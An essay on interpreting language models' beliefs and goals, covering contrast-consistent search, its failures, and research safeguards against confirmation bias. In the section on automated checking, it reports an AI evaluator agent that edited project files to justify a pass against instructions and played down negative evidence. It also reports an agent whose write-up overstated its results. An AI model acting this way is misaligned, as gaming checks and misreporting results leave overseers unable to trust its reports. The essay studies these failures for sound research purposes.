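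Davidson defended charity partly by arguing that nobody can interpret without it, and partly by arguing that causes help determine what a belief is about. If rain regularly causes a certain belief, that is a reason to think the belief is about rain, so a person's beliefs about their surroundings can't be mostly false. This argument is fairly convincing for beliefs about rain and chairs, but much less so for beliefs about monetary policy or about whether a conversation is a test. It also shows only that the interpreter and subject must agree on many things, not that they agree on any particular one.

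*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes that Davidson inferred norms of coherence and rationality from the constraints on a successful interpreter. That inference seems risky because a subject may be able to think things that an observer can't work out from the outside, especially if another observer could look inside.

One alternative is to attribute intelligible errors instead of as many truths as possible. Richard Grandy called this the principle of humanity in 1973. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he happens to be a philosopher. If we wanted to make Paul's statement true, we would say he was talking about the man in the garden. It makes more sense to say he is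 wrong about the man in front of him. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Lewis held a similar view. He thought we should attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training.

This works well for some of a model's mistakes. If a model names last year's prime minister as the current one, we can sensibly infer that its training data ended too early. Gemma's mistake about randomNum(max, min) was also intelligible, because the parameter names would mislead a hurried programmer. But no person has had a model's training, so we can't reliably judge which errors would be natural for it. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein decline to use reasonableness as a standard because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

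### Reading attitudes from the computation

Lewis's imaginary task is closer to a real one for AI, since researchers can record every weight and activation. Chalmers calls the new project computational interpretation. It aims to work out a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case, from the computational facts about the system and any relevant facts about its environment.

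He argues that finding a model's concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding a complete proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents a certain group as often being refused loans may believe that this happens or may have it as a goal.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term challenge. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A practical log would record only the attitudes that are active or important.

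Philosophers mostly decide what a state represents by looking at information (what causes the state) and use (what the state then causes). Most interpretability methods are stronger on one than on the other. Probes measure information. Researchers rely on use when they edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model will even advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit hasn't changed a belief in the way that persuading a person would.

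Chalmers describes an experiment that combines the two. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations for one square from a black piece to a white one, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece there. This is decent evidence that the network has something like a belief about the square.

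Some philosophers object that AI systems have no minds and so can't believe anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This approach is reasonable, but it means that "the model wants to win" may claim very little, and a reader can't tell how much unless the writer specifies the sense of "wants".

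The computation also may not settle what a belief is about. Suppose two copies of a model have identical activations, but one is connected to a real server and the other to a simulation. Both may represent "this server", though only the first is representing a real machine. Chalmers would allow the interpreter to use facts about the environment here. Davidson would have added that the log can never be exact, because he denied that any strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.

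### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. A probe that labels "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Penguins can fly" false is accurate so far. This is charity again, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, and they restrict it to settled and obvious facts, as a sensible interpreter would. But such facts are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe that tracked either of those properties instead of truth would pass too. A probe that correctly detected a model's false beliefs would score lower for doing so. Herrmann and Levinstein plan to deal with false beliefs once a method works on true ones.

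Coherence means the verdicts fit together logically. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup, and disbelieve that the cup is not to the right of the dog. In earlier work, the same two philosophers tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the philosophers added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly".

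Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, so a probe trained on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers. Some evidence suggests that real models lack uniformity, since the direction that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. The standard is mostly for the interpreter's convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would fail it, but Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would still have beliefs in some sense.

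Use means that the model relies on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose someone who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", the model should start recommending the $75 one. Use is often hard to test because it depends on the model's goal. For example, a model could use the same true belief to give more helpful advice or to lie more effectively.

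### Contrast-consistent search

We can test coherence, unlike accuracy, without knowing the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They hoped to find out what a model knows even when its output is false and people can't check it.

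The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" It writes each question out twice, once followed by "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once by "No" (*x*⁻), and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability *p* that the statement is true. The probe never sees a correct answer. Training minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

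[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises the probe for being uncertain, and is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If the probe assigns 0.9 to both statements, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

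The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "yes", so in their evaluations Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the labelling with the higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to be detecting what the model knew rather than what it said.

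### Arbitrary features with a perfect score

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in the right way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to the rest. It would set *p*(*x*⁺) = 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) = 0 for the even-lettered questions, and the reverse for the others. Both terms of the loss would then be zero on every question, so even a probe that detected truth perfectly could not achieve a lower loss.

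They also proved that any probe can be changed to give whatever answers one likes without affecting its score. On each question where the answer should change, one replaces both probabilities with one minus their value. (This proof uses a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can only pick up what the activations make available, and that may not include a count of letters. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. The CCS probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. To do this, a probe has to respond to an odd combination, such as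 "positive" followed by "Banana" or "negative" followed by "Shed".

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than what Alice believed.

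In a third experiment, the prompt left out Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Its worked examples showed her answering correctly, except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On new questions about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, but they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting points, so someone who trained only one could have got either result.

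### Later evidence

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem and helped to explain it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with only one term of the loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS works well. The consistency term was the less useful of the two, although the coherence it expresses was the whole rationale for the method. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, and between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term.

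A probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because every probability there is close to 0.5 and so every pair adds up to about one. The confidence term rules out such directions by pulling the probe towards those with a lot of variation. If the activations vary a lot with truth, the probe finds truth. Otherwise it tends to find something else.

Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to variation. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the positions of the "Yes" and "No" versions of question *i* along some direction, one of their two measures is

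Σ(*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)² / Σ(*a*ᵢ² + *b*ᵢ²)

This is 0 if the two versions are always exactly opposite, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are always the same. Standard algebra can find the best direction, the second best and so on, without depending on a random starting point.

They applied the other measure, which uses a difference instead of a ratio, to a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The direction that scored best was only 53% accurate. It seemed to track whether the suggested outcome was pleasant: after a host served dinner, "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His guests were gracious" was at the other. The second-best direction was 70% accurate and probably did represent truth. But the researchers could tell which was which only by reading examples and checking the correct answers, which CCS was supposed to make unnecessary.

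Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama models. When a maths prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When used to identify which of politicians' claims were factually correct, almost every method sorted the claims better by political leaning than by correctness.

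The same study mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, on which a method should ideally be unsure. None of the methods that did not use correct answers to the task was much more confident about the maths than about the politics. This result is a particular problem for treating a confident, consistent verdict as a belief, because the loss rewards such verdicts whether or not the model has an opinion.

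Attempts to fix this have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, to remove prominent features unrelated to truth. This improved accuracy in several settings, but Canavan and colleagues tried it on some of their tests and did not think it changed their conclusions. Their own combinations of methods only partly helped.

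Instead of using a probe, a newer method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a test designed to make this method fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since the preference was arbitrary, but it shows that the method finds a concept the model already associates with the task, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind.

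### What coherence leaves open

Coherence does not identify a model's beliefs, because many other things also obey the rules of logic. "True in the Sherlock Holmes stories" obeys them nearly as well as "true" does, and so does "true according to Alice", if Alice is consistent. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is "believed by most Westerners". This can break the rules, since most Westerners have no opinion on some questions, but it would pass a coherence test that used only well-known facts.

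Adding more rules of logic, such as those for "and" and "or", would eliminate crude features like "Banana" but not a well-drawn character. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people and groups will write.

The other standards can rule out some interpretations. Questions that Alice gets wrong and the model should get right would separate her beliefs from the model's. Testing whether the model uses a representation is stronger, but a model writing Alice's lines also uses its representation of what she believes. Researchers therefore have to intervene when the model is acting for itself, for example when it is choosing which file to delete. Even then, they have to decide whether a model trained to play a helpful assistant is acting for itself or playing another character.

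Goals are harder to identify than beliefs. CCS relies on consistency, but a person can want both to stay in bed and to get up, so the method has no obvious counterpart for desires. Chalmers notes that probing doesn't extend easily to goals without some independent way of knowing what the goals are. For now, the best approach may be to infer goals from beliefs and behaviour. If researchers could reliably tell what the model believes about umbrellas, they could learn a good deal about its goals from its advice to take a newspaper. They would have to establish those beliefs without assuming that the model means well.

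## Research practices that guard against confirmation bias

Researchers who trust or distrust a model can't become neutral just by deciding to, but they can make it harder for their expectations to affect the result. One way is preregistration, which means writing down a prediction and the rule for judging it before seeing the data, so that they can't quietly adjust the test to suit the explanation they favour.

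Such adjustments needn't be dishonest. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a neuron affects translation, and can choose among three ways of removing it, four datasets and two measures of the effect. That makes 24 versions of the experiment. If the neuron does nothing, and each version has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one version seems to work is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

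The real figure would be lower because the versions overlap, but still well above 5%. A researcher who switches datasets because the first one "looked noisy" can usually defend the choice, but might never have looked for noise if the first result had been positive.

### Fixing the rules in advance

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors that language models make in mathematics, shows what a preregistration can contain. For each of five models, the researchers saved a short document in git, a system that records successive versions of files, before computing any results on the held-out data. The document specified how they would split the data, which layers they would test, how they would compute the direction to change, and six predictions, each with a number that would count as a pass. They reported the misses as well as the passes.

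Chen, who studied how well one can score explanations without reading them, also fixed the wording of some conclusions in advance. In one experiment, Chen trained a small model to predict which words in a snippet activate a feature, given the feature's explanation. The strongest activation was in the middle of most snippets, so the model might have learned to look there and ignore the explanation. Chen decided beforehand to conclude that it had learned this shortcut only if it kept at least half its score when the explanation was blank and lost at least half on snippets cut at random points. The model lost 63% of its score on the randomly cut snippets but kept only 12% with a blank explanation, so Chen reported the shortcut as "not shown".

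Another of Chen's results could easily have been used to support a different conclusion. Chen also trained the same kind of model without explanations, and it scored 0.438, 83% of the original's 0.526. This suggests that the explanations added little on those snippets. The original may have done badly with a blank explanation only because it had never seen one in training. Chen reports both results, but readers can see which one Chen had chosen to decide the question.

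Analyses that Chen thought of after seeing the data have a dagger (†) beside them. One was a mark-counting rule, which Chen then froze and tested again on 500 new features. This is a good way to check an exploratory finding, although it requires data that nobody has looked at.

Plans also change for good reasons. Chen had planned one way of reading predictions from an open model, but it failed on 21 of 100 trial sequences, so Chen changed it before the full run and listed the change. The paper also lists a planned comparison with a current language model that never took place. Reporting such changes lets readers judge whether they were made for good reasons.

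Preregistering a test doesn't remove the problem of running many tests. When Chen corrected the 19 *p*-values in the main text for multiple comparisons, three rose above 0.05.

Readers also need to check that the rules were written before the results. Chen plans to release the preregistration file when the paper is published, so for now readers have to take this on trust. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, released its preregistration file, with later changes added as dated amendments. Git lets users set the date of an entry, so a copy published when the rules were written would be better evidence still.

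*Natural Ungrokking* also has a third category for predictions, besides passed and failed. The researchers call a prediction unscoreable if the measuring method fails a check of its own, so a broken measurement can't count for or against the prediction. They also named results that would refute their claims, and two of the seven that applied occurred.

### Predicting results for networks nobody has studied

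A prediction is less impressive if the researcher already knows the network well. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, therefore asks researchers to make predictions about new networks. The procedure, called Predict–Intervene–Validate, has three stages:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, preregister it before generating the test data, and test it on networks that played no part in developing the idea.
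2. **Intervene.** Edit the weights or hold activations at fixed values, with controls for other causes, and check how the effect changes with the size of the intervention.
3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim itself holds under new conditions, without changing any settings to make it fit.

Bugaud tested a blind prediction on 300 new Elman networks, an early kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of a network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input. The prediction scored 0.97, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. At the cut-off Bugaud had preregistered, 97.8% of the flagged cases were correct, and the prediction found 92.0% of the true cases.

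Editing the weights had the expected effect in all 393 controlled trials, and the claim held in all 160 trials on problems scaled up by a factor of 12.5. If those 160 trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, at the 95% confidence level.

Bugaud tested 15 hypotheses, and 13 failed to reach their preregistered thresholds. This may be the most instructive result, because a reader who saw only the two that passed would not know how many had been tested.

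This procedure is harder to apply to a large language model. Bugaud could test hundreds of Elman networks because they are small, but training 300 copies of Claude to test an explanation of one circuit would be impractical. Researchers can still make blind predictions about new prompts. These predictions test whether the explanation holds across one model's inputs, but not whether the same mechanism develops in other models.

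### Testing against a named rival

A successful preregistered prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same thing, so researchers should name a rival and look for an input on which their predictions differ. Heimersheim and Janiak did this in 2023 when they studied how a small language model completes the documentation of Python functions.

A Python function begins with a list of its arguments, the inputs it takes. Programmers often describe these one by one in a passage called a docstring. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) gives an example in which the arguments are load, size, files and last. The docstring has already described load and size, and the model has to predict that files comes next. The model got such cases right about 75% of the time.

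The model could have produced "files" by any of three methods. It could have tracked names, finding "size" in the list of arguments and taking the name after it. It could have copied by position, since the third line of the docstring describes the third argument. Or it could have ruled out the names that had already appeared twice and preferred the earliest of the rest.

Heimersheim and Janiak added extra names to the list of arguments to tell the methods apart. If the list becomes mode, path, load, size, files and last, while the docstring still describes load and then size, the methods give different answers.

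| Method | Predicted next name |
|---|---|
| Take the name after "size" in the list | files |
| Take the third name in the list | load |
| Rule out repeated names and take the earliest of the rest | mode |

Reordering the docstring would also work. If the original function's docstring described size and then files, a model that tracks names would predict "last", while one that copies by position would predict "files".

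On 56% of the prompts with extra names, the model gave the answer that name tracking predicts, compared with 17% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the model can track names, but it doesn't rule out copying by position as well. Heimersheim and Janiak were quite certain that the model used both methods to some degree. The fall from 75% to 56% fits that view, but they also thought the new prompts were odd and expected them to be harder for the model. It would help to count how many of the wrong answers match what copying by position predicts.

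Heimersheim and Janiak then looked for the circuit behind name tracking, using only the prompts with extra names. The eight attention heads they identified scored 42% on their own, and adding three more raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model. They say they probably found most of the core mechanism but did not follow up several leads. Their circuit explains how the model tracks names, which may be only part of how it completes an ordinary docstring.

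Mechanistic Validity, a website with a framework for judging claims about circuits, uses this case as an example of an unresolved conflict. Its *Case Study* says that the circuit might be doing "variable binding" (keeping track of which name belongs to which argument) or merely copying by position, and wrongly claims that the two accounts make the same predictions on the prompts tested. Heimersheim and Janiak added the extra names so that copying by position would give the wrong answer. The site also says that the model was GPT-2 Small, when it was a four-layer model with only attention heads. The site names no author whose expertise might support its claims, and its verdicts on particular papers need checking against the originals.

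*Interpretive Validity* (2026) sensibly advises researchers to test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, and either reject them or report that the evidence doesn't decide between them. But researchers choose these alternatives themselves and may choose weak ones. It would be better to ask someone who doubts the explanation to choose the alternatives, and to agree with them beforehand on what each result would mean.

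### Checks by other people and by programs

Preregistration and rivals don't help if the code doesn't do what the paper describes. Reviewers rarely have time to run the code, so they mostly judge the written account. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects. People had written ten, and AI agents had produced the other 20, half of which were replications of published work and half answers to open questions.

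One agent-written project reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms, but the evaluator got 0.72. The scores differed because the original code used only the first 20 examples, which the project did not disclose. This shortcut made the result look worse than it was, but it could easily have made it look better. Another agent tried to replicate the work on the indirect-object circuit. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the report said that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the original paper's conclusion, which would be an unusually clear case of confirmation bias.

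Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. The evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. The evaluator's verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. When Bai and colleagues didn't let it run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average.

The comparison somewhat favours the evaluator, which ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. Each project had only one human reviewer, who was also one of the paper's authors. Some of the disagreements were about how to read the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but many of these failures came from missing packages or mismatched arrays, which don't make a finding false.

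The evaluator could also be biased, so an automated reviewer evidently needs some of the same safeguards as the researchers it reviews. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to, and it played down negative evidence when its instructions were unclear. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes.

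Some problems appear only when someone compares several papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods were too different to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where people could add criticisms, failed replications and negative results to a paper at any time. Experts would turn the practices that worked into guidelines. The platform would also track which arguments each claim depends on, so that if someone refuted an argument, readers could see which other claims relied on it.

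This would give researchers a place to report negative results. Those who expect a positive result may see little point in writing a whole paper about not finding one. But Lan and colleagues say that the platform has no users yet.

Journals and conferences could also ask for better evidence before accepting a paper. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, offer a checklist for papers on explaining AI models. They used a language model to survey 617 such papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as containing a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. (When the team checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%.)

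They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eight either had not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, based on their expectations. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to take part.

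### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues propose three standards an explanation should meet before anyone uses it to evaluate a model. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, by which they mean that the method finds the same mechanism each time and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It should also be predictive, so that people can use it to identify problems before the model shows them.

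Their standard of reproducibility requires more than getting the same number from the same code. Anyone could rerun the analysis in the doctor example and get the same result, but the explanation "detects doctors" would still fail if it didn't hold for women doctors.

Some researchers think many current explanations of models' internals are inadequate. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, so it is unclear what the feature represents. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to pick the real cause. In one cited case, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text. A preregistered test on more chat conversations would probably have missed this failure.

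Some methods, such as concept bottleneck models, have done better, at least within a narrow field. These models predict concepts that experts have chosen, then base their answers on those concepts. Lee and colleagues cite a study of knee X-rays in which experts improved the results by correcting the predicted concepts. Making such corrections is a fairly direct test of whether the concepts matter to the answer. But experts have to supply the concepts, which don't transfer easily to other tasks and sometimes not even to other datasets.

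### The costs of these practices

Researchers need some freedom to explore before they have a prediction worth registering. Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the word "param" with "arg" in an experiment, not realising that the model treats "param" specially. Preregistering that replacement would have committed them to a misleading test. A better approach is to explore on one set of prompts, write the plan, and reserve another set for the test.

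A stronger objection is that strict standards could slow the invention of better methods, since useful methods in deep learning came well before the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see when a model's predictions became more accurate. Explanations have no comparable measure, so Moshkovitz and colleagues expect more methods to add to the confusion. Their reply seems right about methods that promise to help people make decisions, but it applies less to early work on how networks function, which they mostly exempt from their criticism.

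Preregistration also can't fix a bad measure. In the doctor example, even an honest and precise prediction about new sentences wouldn't show whether the explanation was right if all the sentences were about male doctors.

Even a sensible test may be too weak to detect the effect it was designed for. Chen preregistered a test of whether flaws in the scoring data change how features rank, and the result was "ranking harm not shown". Chen then planted an artificial cue in real data to check whether the test could detect such harm. The test reported harm in none of 200 attempts with the cue on half the features, and in none with the cue on every feature. But the cue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect, and the test's sensitivity is still unknown. Researchers should ideally try a test on a case with a known answer before they commit to using it.

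Checking also takes time. The human experts in Bai and colleagues' study spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than three on those written by people. The study's automated evaluator took under half an hour for most agent-written projects and about an hour for the others, so automation could make routine checks much more practical.

There is still little evidence that any of these practices makes interpretability findings more accurate. Bugaud's results come from one mechanism in small networks, and Bai and colleagues counted problems in finished projects without measuring whether fixing them led to better explanations. A more direct test would use models with planted mechanisms. Some teams would preregister their tests and name a rival explanation, others would work as usual, and the organisers would count how many teams in each group found the right mechanism.
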